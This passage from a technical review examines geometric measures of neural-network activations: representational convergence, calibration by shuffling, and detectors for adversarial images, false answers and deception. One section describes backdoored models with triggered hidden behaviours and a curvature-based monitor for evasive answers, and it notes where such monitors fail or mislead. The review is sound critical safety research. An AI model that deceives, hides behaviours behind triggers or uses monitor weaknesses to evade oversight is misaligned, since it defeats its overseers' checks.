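The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours in one model that are also among its k nearest neighbours in the other, averaged over all inputs. Huh and colleagues used k = 10.

The other common measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Shift each cloud so that its average is zero, and write the activations as matrices X and Y with one row per input. Then

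CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. CKA is high when pairs of inputs with a large inner product in one model also have a large inner product in the other. The two models can have different numbers of coordinates. If each has only one, CKA is the squared correlation between them.

Take three invented models that place five words on a line:

| | dog | wolf | cat | car | truck | Neighbour score with model 1 (k = 1) | CKA with model 1 |
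|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11 | | |
| Model 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 0.4 | 0.93 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 0 | −22 | 10 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.32 |

In Model 2, "wolf" and "cat" trade places. The animals stay far from the vehicles, so CKA remains high, but only "car" and "truck" keep their nearest neighbour. In Model 3, "cat" is far from the other words. Every word keeps its nearest neighbour ("cat" is still closest to "wolf"), but CKA falls to 0.32. Researchers therefore call CKA a global measure and the neighbour score a local one.

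### Scores for unrelated models

Two unrelated models share some neighbours by chance. If each input's k neighbours in each model are a random selection from the other n − 1 inputs, the expected neighbour score is k/(n − 1). This is 0.25 for one neighbour among the five words and 0.0098 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs. It does not depend on how many coordinates the models have.

The chance level of CKA is higher in wider models. Random points in a space with many more coordinates than points are all nearly the same distance apart. Two such clouds have almost the same shape, so it hardly matters which point in one corresponds to which point in the other, and CKA is close to 1. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over all random pairings:

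chance level of CKA = √(PR₁ × PR₂) / (n − 1),

where PR₁ and PR₂ are the participation ratios of the two clouds. For independent Gaussian data with d equally varying coordinates in each model, this works out at about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.11 for 128 coordinates, 0.50 for 1,024 and 0.80 for 4,096. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers their participation ratio and so the chance level.

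The inflation also affects models that really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of inputs, CKA between two noisy copies of the same signal approaches 1 as the width grows, however weak the signal is.

Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models should match, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 32-layer models have 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs of layers. If the models are unrelated, about 51 of these pairs will still exceed a threshold that chance scores exceed 5 percent of the time. If the chance scores are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest of 1,024 will be about 0.082 on average, compared with 0.076 for the highest of 144 pairs from two 12-layer models. Neighbouring layers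 resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but deeper models still tend to get higher maximum scores by chance.

### Shuffling the captions

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level from the activations themselves, using a permutation test:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each image is matched with a random caption. Use the same new order in every layer of the language model.
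3. Calculate the scores for all the layer pairs again and keep the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 500 times, with a new random order each time.
5. Put the original score together with the 500 shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of these 501 scores that are at least as high as the original, so it cannot be lower than 1/501, or about 0.002.
6. Take the 476th lowest of the 501 scores as the threshold τ, which unrelated models exceed at most 5 percent of the time.

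The corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ) if the original score s is at least the threshold τ, and zero otherwise. For example, with a threshold of 0.25, a score of 0.40 becomes 0.20 and a perfect score stays at 1.

Shuffling breaks the link between images and captions but leaves both clouds unchanged, much as surrogate data keep the spectrum of a time series but discard its other structure. Taking the highest score across layer pairs after each shuffle gives the shuffled data as many chances to produce a high score as the real data. In a simulation with unrelated models, Gröger and colleagues found that correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave higher scores to deeper models. With their full procedure, the scores did not rise with depth.

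### What remained of the trend

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of images and captions with all 204 pairings of 12 language models and 17 vision models. They then measured how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Score | Correlation before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA, a variant with a chance level of zero for any one pair of layers | 0.65 | −0.01 |
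| Mutual neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in CKA weakened considerably, though a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible. All 204 pairs still had similarity scores significantly above chance on both kinds of measure.

Calibration confirmed the original finding for mutual neighbours. Huh and colleagues had also reported the score for the best pair of layers, which favours deeper models, so calibration could have removed this trend too. The trend barely changed, so neither width nor depth can explain it.

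Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower version, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs are close to each other. They add that the models do not agree on how close these neighbours are. Their evidence comes from a version of CKA that counts two inputs as similar only if they are very close together. Its raw scores were near 1 but fell to about zero after correction.

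This evidence is weak because the version they used probably could not detect agreement about distances. It gives two inputs at distance r a similarity of exp(−r²/2σ²), with σ = 0.1. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one vision model, an image and its nearest neighbour among the 1,024 have an average cosine similarity of about 0.80. For vectors of length 1, that corresponds to a distance of 0.63, which the formula converts to a similarity of about two in a billion. Even nearest neighbours then count as unrelated, so the matrix of similarities is almost the same for any two models, and shuffling hardly changes the score.

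### Neighbours without distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests the role of distances more directly. CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities, whereas the neighbour score is local and uses only the identity of the neighbours. To separate these two differences, the paper adds a global measure that ignores distances, the share of edges that the minimum spanning trees of the two clouds have in common. This score also rose with model size after correction, and all 204 pairs were again significant.

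They then weighted each shared neighbour or edge by how closely its length matches in the two models. They put the distances in both models on a common scale and set the weight to exp(−|log(distance in model 1 / distance in model 2)|/τ), where τ is now a tolerance rather than a threshold.

| Tolerance τ | Weight if the distances differ by 10% | Neighbour score that remains | Tree score that remains |
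|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores must fall as the tolerance shrinks, and the last row requires almost exact agreement. The first two rows are roughly what we would expect if the distances between shared neighbours typically differed by 10 to 20 percent between models. Whether that difference is large depends on how much distances vary within each model, and they may not vary much in a high-dimensional point cloud.

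You et al. found that the trend in similarity with model size flattened as they required closer agreement on distances, for both neighbours and trees. More capable models therefore share more neighbours, but their exact distances become only slightly more similar. The more neighbours two models share, the more similar their results would be in a search for similar items, but a distance threshold chosen for one model might not work for the other.

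The two models differ in which pairs are farther apart, not just in how they stretch the distances. Shi and colleagues tested whether stretching alone could explain the discrepancy by looking for an increasing function that converts one model's squared distances into the other's. Beyond a simple rescaling and shift, such a function explained at most about 0.1 percent of the discrepancy.

Shi and colleagues also doubt that the spanning tree provides separate, global evidence, because it always contains the edge from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the five-word example, the trees of models 1 and 3 share three nearest-neighbour edges and differ only in the fourth edge, which joins the animals to the vehicles. In the vision and language models, nearest-neighbour edges made up about 88 percent of the shared edges. The other edges agreed more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues could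 not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

### A correction that can reverse a trend

The loss of the global trend is open to dispute. Shi and colleagues found that the threshold for the best pair of layers closely follows the highest chance level of any pair, which may not be the pair with the highest score. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.30 and its threshold is 0.10, while a large model's best score is 0.36 and its threshold is 0.25. The corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.15, so the order reverses. If the large model's best pair had a chance level of only 0.10, correcting that pair by its own chance level would give 0.29, and the large model would still score higher.

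The p-value is still valid in this case because it only tests whether the two models are related at all. The problem arises when researchers compare corrected scores across models of different sizes.

Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between CKA and model size separately in four families of language models:

| Family | Best pair of layers, before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
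| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When the paper compared fixed layers instead, either halfway through the models or at the end, the trend in corrected CKA kept its sign in all four families. The paper reasonably concludes that global convergence remains an open question, but this is not evidence for convergence, because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three model sizes each, too few for a significant trend.

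The two teams also disagree about unbiased CKA. Its trend vanished after correction in Gröger and colleagues' analysis, but changed by no more than 0.06 in any of the four families Shi and colleagues studied. One difference between the analyses is that Gröger and colleagues calculated a single correlation across all their language models, while Shi and colleagues looked within families.

Preprocessing can matter even more than calibration. Huh and colleagues' method limits extreme activation values before scaling each vector to length 1. After Shi and colleagues subtracted the chance level, the BLOOMZ trends halfway through the models were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mutual neighbours with this step, but −1.00 and −0.92 without it. Shuffling cannot reveal this problem because the shuffled data go through the same preprocessing.

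### What shuffling cannot rule out

A low p-value means that the match between images and captions matters, but broad categories alone could be enough to produce one. Suppose the 1,024 inputs fall into 16 topics of 64, and two models agree on the topics but arrange the inputs within each topic independently. Each input's ten nearest neighbours are then a random choice from the other 63 in its topic, so the expected neighbour score is 10/63, or 0.16. This equals the highest score that Huh and colleagues reported and is 16 times the chance level.

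Koepke and colleagues argue that the agreement that survives calibration is mostly of this kind. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1 percent of the sample, which is not very local. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million images and captions instead, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The score stayed stable when they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the sample.

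Two models can still agree on fairly detailed categories when their score falls. With 15 million inputs, agreement on just 16 topics would give a score of about 0.00001, while a score of 0.008 would be expected from agreement on about 12,000 equally large categories. Even so, two models with the same representation would share nearly all their neighbours at every scale. Shi and colleagues found that, with up to 16,384 inputs, the score hardly fell for copies of one language model trained from different random starting points.

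Shuffling also cannot rule out shared training data as an explanation. Two language models that have read the same web pages may place two passages close together because both learned the same association from the same source. Shuffling the passages destroys this similarity, so the test correctly treats it as real. But the similarity is not evidence that models trained on independent data would converge on the same representation of the world. Testing that would require training models on data that do not overlap.

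Architecture and the choice of inputs can have a similar effect. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Untrained models can still preserve similarities that are already present in the text, such as shared words. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a representation combines a model with the data used to test it, so the models alone are unlikely to explain the alignment. Gröger and colleagues got corrected scores of zero when they passed the same inputs through two unrelated random networks, but those inputs were random Gaussian vectors, which have no words or topics to preserve.

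More restricted shuffles can test some of these explanations. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling within groups when the inputs are not independent, and the same method would work for topics. Shuffling captions about birds only among themselves, for example, preserves the similarity that comes from shared topics. A score that still exceeds the new threshold would show that the models' representations are also similar within topics.

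## Geometric signals for adversarial inputs, false answers and deception

Researchers have proposed geometric measurements as warning signs, on the theory that an altered image, a false answer or a deceptive reply leaves a trace in the activations even when the output looks normal. In its first tests, local intrinsic dimension detected altered images very well and false answers fairly well, but it mostly scored much lower in later tests with other images, models and answers. Geometric measures of alignment and deception are newer and have been tested with fewer controls.

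### Adversarial images

An adversarial image has been altered so that a classifier mislabels it, often too slightly for people to notice. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tried to detect such images from the dimension of the cloud of activations around each image's own. They reasoned that ordinary images lie near low-dimensional surfaces, and that an alteration that can change every pixel pushes an image off its surface. Its nearest neighbours would then come from several surfaces, which together extend in more directions than any one does.

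To measure this local dimension, they applied the maximum-likelihood estimator to the 20 or 30 nearest images in a random batch of 100 unaltered images. They did this at every layer and trained a simple classifier on the estimates.

They tested five ways of altering images from three collections: handwritten digits, small photographs and house numbers. Detectors are usually scored by AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen altered image above a randomly chosen unaltered one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Local dimension scored between 0.82 and nearly 1. On the most effective kind of alteration it scored 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 for two earlier detectors combined. Trained only on the simplest kind of alteration, the detector still scored 0.82 to 0.93 on photographs altered in the other four ways.

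Ma and colleagues also made a noisy version of each image that differed from the original as much as the altered version did. On the small photographs, the noisy images had about the same local dimension as ordinary ones, so the size of the change cannot explain the result.

A high estimate of local dimension does not show that adversarial images occupy a high-dimensional region. A point on a flat plane with many neighbours around it has an estimate of 2. Moving the point straight off the plane by the distance to its farthest neighbour makes the distances to its neighbours more alike and raises the estimate to about 6.5, although the neighbours still lie on a plane. The estimate therefore partly reflects how far an image is from the others. This is not a problem for a detector, but a simpler measure of distance might work as well. Ma and colleagues give an artificial example in which the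 average distance to the neighbours fails and local dimension succeeds, but their main text does not test average distance on real images.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, varied how strongly the network favours the wrong label, which they call the confidence of the adversarial image. The original tests had used low-confidence images for the most effective method. The results for small photographs were:

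| Altered images | AUC | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, lowest confidence | 0.99 | 89% |
| Original method, medium confidence | 0.83 | 43% |
| Related method, lowest confidence | 0.82 | 43% |

The detector had an advantage because it was trained on images made in exactly the same way as the test images. When Lu and colleagues trained it on a mixture of confidence levels instead, it caught fewer than 45 percent of the images at every level. The table also shows that a detector can have an AUC above 0.8 and still miss most of the altered images, because the AUC averages over all thresholds and a detector in use has only one.

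One plausible explanation is that low-confidence images are borderline cases. The network gives most ordinary images a clear label, but its output for a barely mislabelled image lies between two labels, far from the main clusters. This would fit Ma and colleagues' finding that, for small photographs, local dimension separated the groups only in the last layers and most clearly in the output. The signal would then detect borderline outputs rather than adversarial images in general.

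Lu and colleagues also took images made to fool one network and tested them on another. At the highest confidence, at least 94 percent of the altered digits fooled the second network, and the detector caught only 31 to 36 percent of them. For photographs, it caught 1 to 23 percent. The photograph result is weaker evidence against the detector than it looks, because the second network still labelled most of those images correctly, so there was often no error to detect.

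### Local dimension and false answers

Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*. They expected true answers to have a low dimension because they resemble natural human text, and false answers to have a higher one because they mix the human-written question with content the model made up.

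They had two Llama-2 models answer 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. Two of the datasets supply a passage to read, and the other two test what the model remembers. They measured the local dimension at the last token of each answer, using 500 neighbours and a correction for uneven density. For comparison, they calculated the semantic entropy, which requires several answers to the same question and measures how much they differ in meaning. The AUC scores were:

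| Dataset | Local dimension, 7B | Semantic entropy, 7B | Local dimension, 13B | Semantic entropy, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (with passage) | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| TydiQA (with passage) | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA (from memory) | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| HotpotQA (from memory) | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

In a sample of 1,000 TriviaQA answers, the uncorrected estimate was 9.4 for true answers and 12.4 for false ones. For CoQA, the estimates were 14.5 for true answers and 16.6 for false ones.

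Detection depended on the choice of layer. The average local dimension rose and then fell across the layers, and detection scores did the same one or two layers later. Yin and colleagues therefore used the layer just after the peak in dimension. Applying this rule requires no labels, but they derived it from detection scores on the same four datasets.

The measure is probably not local. It used a quarter of the dataset as neighbours, and detection was best when the number of neighbours approached the size of the whole dataset. With that many neighbours, the formula compares a typical distance in the cloud with the distance to the farthest answer. The result describes where an answer lies relative to all the others, which may well be informative, rather than the dimension around that answer.

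Answer length could also affect the result. Yin and colleagues counted an answer as true if its ROUGE-L overlap with the reference answer was at least 0.5. In the usual version of ROUGE-L, a ten-word answer that contains a correct two-word reference scores only 0.33, so it counts as false because it is wordy. They report that other labelling rules gave similar results. They report no control in their main text for answer length or for the length (norm) of the activation vectors. When they took the neighbours from a different dataset, the scores stayed between 0.72 and 0.77.

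### Newer models and the choice of layer

Two papers from 2026 tested the measure on other models and found scores close to chance. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) followed the original rule for choosing the layer and used five datasets, three of them from the original study. The average AUC was 0.53 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.56 for Mistral 7B. On TriviaQA, where the original score was 0.77, both models scored 0.50.

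This replication was inexact because it used newer, instruction-tuned models and a language model helped to grade their answers. One problem was that Llama 3.1 often kept writing after it had answered the question, so the last token came from a repetition or an unrelated remark. When Wang and colleagues cut every answer after its first sentence, local dimension and all the other detectors improved. The overall dimension of the chosen layers hardly changed, even though a classifier trained on those layers became much more accurate. The cut evidently made true and false answers easier to separate in a way that the overall dimension did not reflect.

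Wang and colleagues instead use dimension to choose a layer. They estimate it with TwoNN at each layer and pick the first peak that isn't followed by a higher estimate within the next seven layers. They then train a small neural network on that layer to recognize false answers. It scored 0.73 for Llama and 0.85 for Mistral. Training a network on every layer and keeping the one with the lowest validation error gave the same scores to two decimals, but took about 30 seconds instead of 10. On summaries of longer texts, choosing the layer by dimension scored higher, with 0.61 against 0.59 for Llama and 0.77 against 0.71 for Mistral.

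This is a safer use of dimension because the estimate only guides where to look. It does not have to be a correct count of anything, and the labelled examples then show whether it was a good guide.

### Two averages instead of a dimension

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found that a much simpler geometric rule detects errors well. They used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and fed each model a correct and an incorrect answer to every question. They averaged the activations of the correct answers to get a point μ₁ and those of the incorrect answers to get μ₂. A new answer x counts as correct if

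|x − μ₁| < |x − μ₂|,

that is, if it lies closer to the average correct answer. On nine models, this rule scored 0.72 to 0.91 in the full space. It scored 0.78 to 0.94 after they used the labels to select eight useful directions, and came within 0.02 of a trained linear probe in the same eight directions.

On the same answers, local dimension scored only 0.51 to 0.58. Cho and colleagues used 20 neighbours rather than 500, and answers that the models had not written themselves, so this does not refute the original result. But low scores are what one would expect if correct and incorrect answers form two clouds of similar shape in different places, because moving a whole cloud does not change the distances inside it, and so does not change its dimension. Cho and colleagues also tested the norm of the activation vector in three models. It scored 0.51, 0.62 and 0.61, and a local-dimension score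 was not clearly better at 0.55, 0.58 and 0.59.

They ran more controls than the other studies. Both answers in a pair are to the same question, which controls for topic. A classifier given only the answer's length scored 0.54. When they added the learned direction to the activations of Qwen2 7B during generation, the share of wrong answers ranged from 61 percent at one extreme to 52 percent at the other, while a random direction made almost no difference. This is evidence that the direction affects the model's output.

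The control for wording is less convincing. Cho and colleagues put phrases such as "Simply put" in front of the answers and found that a probe still scored 0.93 on new questions. But they didn't change the answers, so the probe could still have relied on anything distinctive in how people phrase misconceptions. The paper does not report a classifier that uses only the text of the answers, not the activations, which would test this.

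The rule also depends on the setting. Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone averaged 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. Training on several datasets raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the larger models. On multiple-choice questions, a detector scored 0.96 on supplied answers and 0.69 on answers Qwen2 7B chose itself, which is the case that matters in use. The advantage over asking the model whether its answer is correct was large only on TruthfulQA, at 0.93 against 0.48. On three ordinary datasets, asking scored 0.93 to 0.95.

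### The Alignment Quality Index

The distance between two averages is also the core of a proposed measure of alignment. Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Refusals*, argue that a well-aligned model should keep safe and unsafe material apart in its activations, whatever it writes. Their Alignment Quality Index (AQI) is

AQI = λ × (1/XBI) + (1 − λ) × CHI,

with λ normally set to 0.5. XBI and CHI are two standard measures of how well groups of points separate. Let n be the number of points, D the distance between the two group averages, W the sum of squared distances of all points from their own group's average, and B the sum of squared distances from each point's group average to the overall average. For two groups,

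XBI = W / (n D²) and CHI = (n − 2) × B / W.

For two groups of equal size, B is nD²/4, so CHI is exactly (n − 2)/4 times 1/XBI. The two terms therefore measure the same thing, although Borah and colleagues say that XBI captures local compactness and CHI captures global separation. With 500 pairs of safe and unsafe examples, or 1,000 points, CHI is about 250 times as large as 1/XBI and makes up 99.6 percent of the total. CHI also roughly doubles when the number of examples doubles, even if the groups keep the same shape. Borah and colleagues report scores from 0 to 1 but do not explain the rescaling in the main text.

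The activations come from all the layers, combined with weights that Borah and colleagues trained to push safe and unsafe examples apart. They compared four cases based on Llama-2-Chat 7B, using 500 pairs:

| Case | AQI | Score from GPT-4 | Score from a model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human preferences between answers | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Trained to be helpful and harmless | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
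| Trained on conversations without safety data | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| First model, facing hostile prompts | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The index ranks the four cases in the same order as the other two scores do. But four cases is a small sample, and the fourth case uses the same model as the first, with different prompts.

The safe and unsafe prompts differ in more than safety. The safe prompts come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, while the unsafe ones come from three collections of harmful requests and hate speech. A model with no safety training could separate a question about the Battle of Hastings from a racist slogan by topic or style. Borah and colleagues acknowledge that topic and vocabulary may create spurious clusters. In their main text, they do not report a comparison with harmless prompts on the same topics, such as a question about how to recognize a phishing message.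 They also do not report controls for text length or vector norm, or a comparison with a linear probe.

They put most weight on cases where the index and the other scores disagree. After further training on ordinary conversations, the GPT-4 score barely moved, from 0.83 to 0.82, while AQI fell from 0.85 to 0.68. They call this an early warning, but the main text does not show that the model later behaved worse, so the new training could equally have rearranged the activations harmlessly.

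In another test, they made the model choose its words more randomly. The GPT-4 score fell from 0.82 to 0.42, while AQI fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. They count this stability as a strength. But if the GPT-4 score was right, the model's answers became much worse and AQI barely changed.

### Curvature and evasive answers

Researchers at Anthropic trained models with hidden behaviours that appear only after a trigger, and a linear probe detected these behaviours with more than 99 percent accuracy. The researchers warned that this result might be an artifact of how they had inserted the behaviours. Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference II*, looked for a geometric signal that does not depend on such training. He used two ordinary small models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, without training them further. He gave them a conversation in which the assistant has made a recommendation and the user asks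 whether it should be disclosed. The conversation had five versions, which gave the assistant different private thoughts, from honest to malicious. Each model answered each version 100 times.

The measure follows an activation as it changes from one step of the network to the next:

A′ = sum over all steps of (S + γκ).

S is the length of the step, κ is how sharply the path bends there, and γ is 1. Manson calls the total the "semantic surface area" and reports that its correlation with each of its two parts is above 0.99, so the bending adds almost no information beyond the step lengths.

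Three other language models rated how openly each answer disclosed the recommendation. For Llama, counting only answers on which all three agreed, the averages were as follows, with the number of answers in brackets:

| Private thoughts | Low openness | Medium openness | High openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1,418 (21) | 3,056 (4) | 2,490 (9) |
| Strategic | 1,269 (33) | 5,299 (2) | 2,235 (4) |
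| Deceptive | 1,276 (40) | 2,971 (5) | 2,396 (2) |
| Malicious | 1,220 (39) | 4,228 (2) | 2,400 (9) |

Evasive answers clearly scored lower than open ones, although Manson had proposed that deception creates geometric complexity. A monitor that flagged high values would therefore flag the open answers. The evasive answers also scored about the same whether the private thoughts were honest or malicious, which suggests that the measure reflects the kind of answer rather than the motive behind it.

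The results for Gemma are much weaker. With honest thoughts, the difference was not significant across all 100 answers (p = 0.555). It was significant (p = 0.048) only among the 63 answers on which the raters agreed, of which 60 were evasive and 3 were not. Manson interprets this as a real signal that emerges when the labels are cleaner. But he ran 20 main tests without correcting for their number, and on average one test in 20 would fall below 0.05 by chance alone.

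Manson divided the measure by the length of the response so that longer answers would not automatically score higher. The paper does not make clear whether the sum includes the prompt. If it does, dividing by the response length alone favours short answers. With a 300-token prompt and the same amount of change per token, a 100-token answer would score twice as high as a 300-token one.

The paper argues that linear probes would probably miss these patterns, but it does not test any. Because the raters saw only the visible answers, readers could spot every case of evasion in the study. The study therefore did not test whether the measure can detect deception that the text conceals.

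### Which controls the studies report

Where a control is missing, nobody can yet say whether the measure adds anything to the simpler explanation, but that is not evidence that the measure would fail the control. For the two uses of local dimension, the table includes the later tests by other researchers.

| Measure | Answer length | Vector norm | Topic | Simple linear probe | New models | New data |
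|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local dimension, images | Does not apply | Not reported | Altered and unaltered versions of the same images | Not reported | Weak on digits made to fool another network | 0.82 to 0.93 on other kinds of alteration |
| Local dimension, answers | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported; a trained neural network averaged 0.61 to 0.62 | 0.53 and 0.56 | 0.72 to 0.77 with neighbours from other datasets |
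| Two averages | Length alone scored 0.54 | Correlation with the probe below 0.15 | Same question for both answers | Within 0.02 | Worked on nine models, each with its own averages | 0.39 to 0.66 for probes trained on one dataset |
| Alignment Quality Index | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Variants of one model | Not reported |
| Surface area | Divided by response length | Not reported | One scenario throughout | Not reported | Two models | Not reported |

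### False alarms and unfounded reassurance

A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time, blocks a legitimate image or withholds a correct answer. When errors are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 are false, and a detector has an AUC of 0.75, about what Yin and colleagues reported. If the scores of true and false answers follow normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that flags 10 percent of the true answers catches about 37 percent of the false ones. The detector then raises 950 false alarms and about 186 correct ones, and misses about 314 false answers.

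Deception may be rarer still. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a detector that always catches it and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the others raises about 100 false alarms for each deceptive answer it catches. People who get that many false alarms tend to stop checking the alarms. A developer who trusts them may retrain or withdraw a model that had nothing wrong with it.

Unfounded reassurance is harder to notice because nothing is flagged. A developer might release a model because its alignment score is high, or drop a slower check because a detector seems to cover the same risk. This does more harm than having no detector. The harm is greatest when the signal reverses in a new setting, as it did when Cho and colleagues applied probes trained on TruthfulQA to another collection of false answers, HaluEval. Scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.47, below chance for every model tested. At the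 lower end of that range, the detector would mostly flag correct answers and let false ones pass.

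## Tests a geometric safety metric should pass

In each case so far, a particular check exposed the artifact, and some part of the original finding usually survived it.

| Claim | Source of the artifact | Test that exposed it | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four variables govern the ice ages | Interpolation between 184 measurements | Reanalysis and comparison with random series | A high-dimensional attractor remains possible |
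| A few variables describe the EEG | Neighbouring moments in an oversampled signal | Surrogate data, and an algorithm less sensitive to autocorrelation | Nonlinearity, clearest during seizures |
| Layers first add dimensions, then remove them | A value at the scale of the sample, read as a limit | A theorem about layers | A reproducible pattern in neighbour distances |
| Nouns have a higher dimension than prepositions | The number of different words in each sample | Samples with equal numbers of words | The peak in the middle layers |
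| One dimension predicts generalization and machine authorship | The learning rate; language and genre | A fixed learning rate; new collections of text | Some separation of texts of the same kind |
| Concepts form simplices and right angles | Whitening, many coordinates, nested word lists | Random words and shuffled vectors | Concept vectors that fit words left out of the fitting |
| Networks converge on one representation | The width and depth of the models | Shuffled captions | Shared neighbours |
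| Local dimension reveals altered images and false answers | Probably borderline outputs, for images; unclear for answers | Other images, models and answers | Good detection in some of the original settings |

Some checks only make sense for data that has an order. An ice core and an EEG are records in time, but activations from separate prompts have no such order. Listing 10,000 Wikipedia passages in a different sequence gives the same cloud of points, so it would make no sense to leave out pairs that are close in time or to use phase-randomized surrogates. The tokens of a single text do have an order, and studies that follow a model through a text need both safeguards. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* is one such study, and it pools the tokens of 50 generated answers. Jaca and colleagues, who also followed a model through its own text, treat their correlation dimension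 as an indicator of deterministic structure rather than a precise value, and compare it with random vectors. But each random vector is independent of the previous ones, so activations that merely drift would differ from them too.

Time order does not always distort the result. Capelli (2026), in *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates*, simulated a small molecule and applied TwoNN to the shapes it passed through. Changing the interval between saved shapes did not systematically change the estimate. Varying the number of tokens between points would be an equally easy check for a language model.

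A researcher can also run a model on another 100,000 prompts or change its weights, but cannot rerun the ice ages, so a small sample is harder to excuse in experiments on networks. The same input gives the same activations, apart from rounding, so "noise" in activations usually means variation that the researcher considers irrelevant, such as the wording of a prompt, rather than instrument error.

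### Name the estimand and the scale

A geometric safety metric needs a written description before anyone measures anything. The description should state the quantity to be measured, the inputs it refers to, the layer and token position, the preprocessing, and the distance over which it will be measured. It passes if another researcher could tell from it what would count as a wrong answer.

A metric described only as "effective dimension" does not pass. *The Price of Meaning* (2026) reports a participation ratio of 158 and a maximum-likelihood estimate of 10.6 for BGE-large, a model that turns texts into vectors. Earlier work had given about 16 for the same model. All three values may be correct, since linear and local dimension can differ widely, but a claim that holds for a dimension of 10.6 may be false for a dimension of 158.

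Chun and colleagues distinguish two versions of the participation ratio. One subtracts each neuron's average over all inputs, and the other subtracts each input's average over all neurons. The two generally give different results, and researchers studying how a network represents a set of inputs usually subtract each neuron's average.

A perfectly clear estimand can still be irrelevant to safety, and this test does nothing to prevent that.

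### Calibrate on known shapes

Calibration means running the estimator on artificial data for which you know the true answer, with the same number of points and coordinates and the same amount of noise as the real measurement. For the participation ratio, you can work out the result by hand.

Take N points from a Gaussian cloud with variance 1 in each of D directions, centred on zero. The true participation ratio is D. The covariance matrix estimated from the points has D diagonal entries that average 1, so its eigenvalues add up to about D. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries. A squared diagonal entry averages 1 + 2/N. The other entries would be zero with unlimited data, but with N points their squares average 1/N, and there are D(D − 1) of them. The total is

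D(1 + 2/N) + D(D − 1)/N = D(D + N + 1)/N,

and dividing D² by this gives

measured participation ratio ≈ DN/(D + N + 1).

For D = 1,000 and N = 100, the result is 91. Normally the cloud's mean must also be estimated from the data, which changes the formula to D(N − 1)/(D + N) and the result to 90. *Structure is in the zoom* (2026) derives this version and finds that it agrees with simulations to within 0.36 percent. The formula also applies to Gaussian clouds with unequal variances, if D is the true participation ratio.

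| True value | Measured with 100 inputs | With 1,000 inputs | With 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 91 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 500 | 909 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 909 | 5,000 |

With 100 inputs, a point cloud of 1,000 dimensions is almost indistinguishable from one of 10,000. *Intention Collapse* (2026) points out that a covariance matrix estimated from N inputs has at most N − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, which caps every measure of dimension that uses them.

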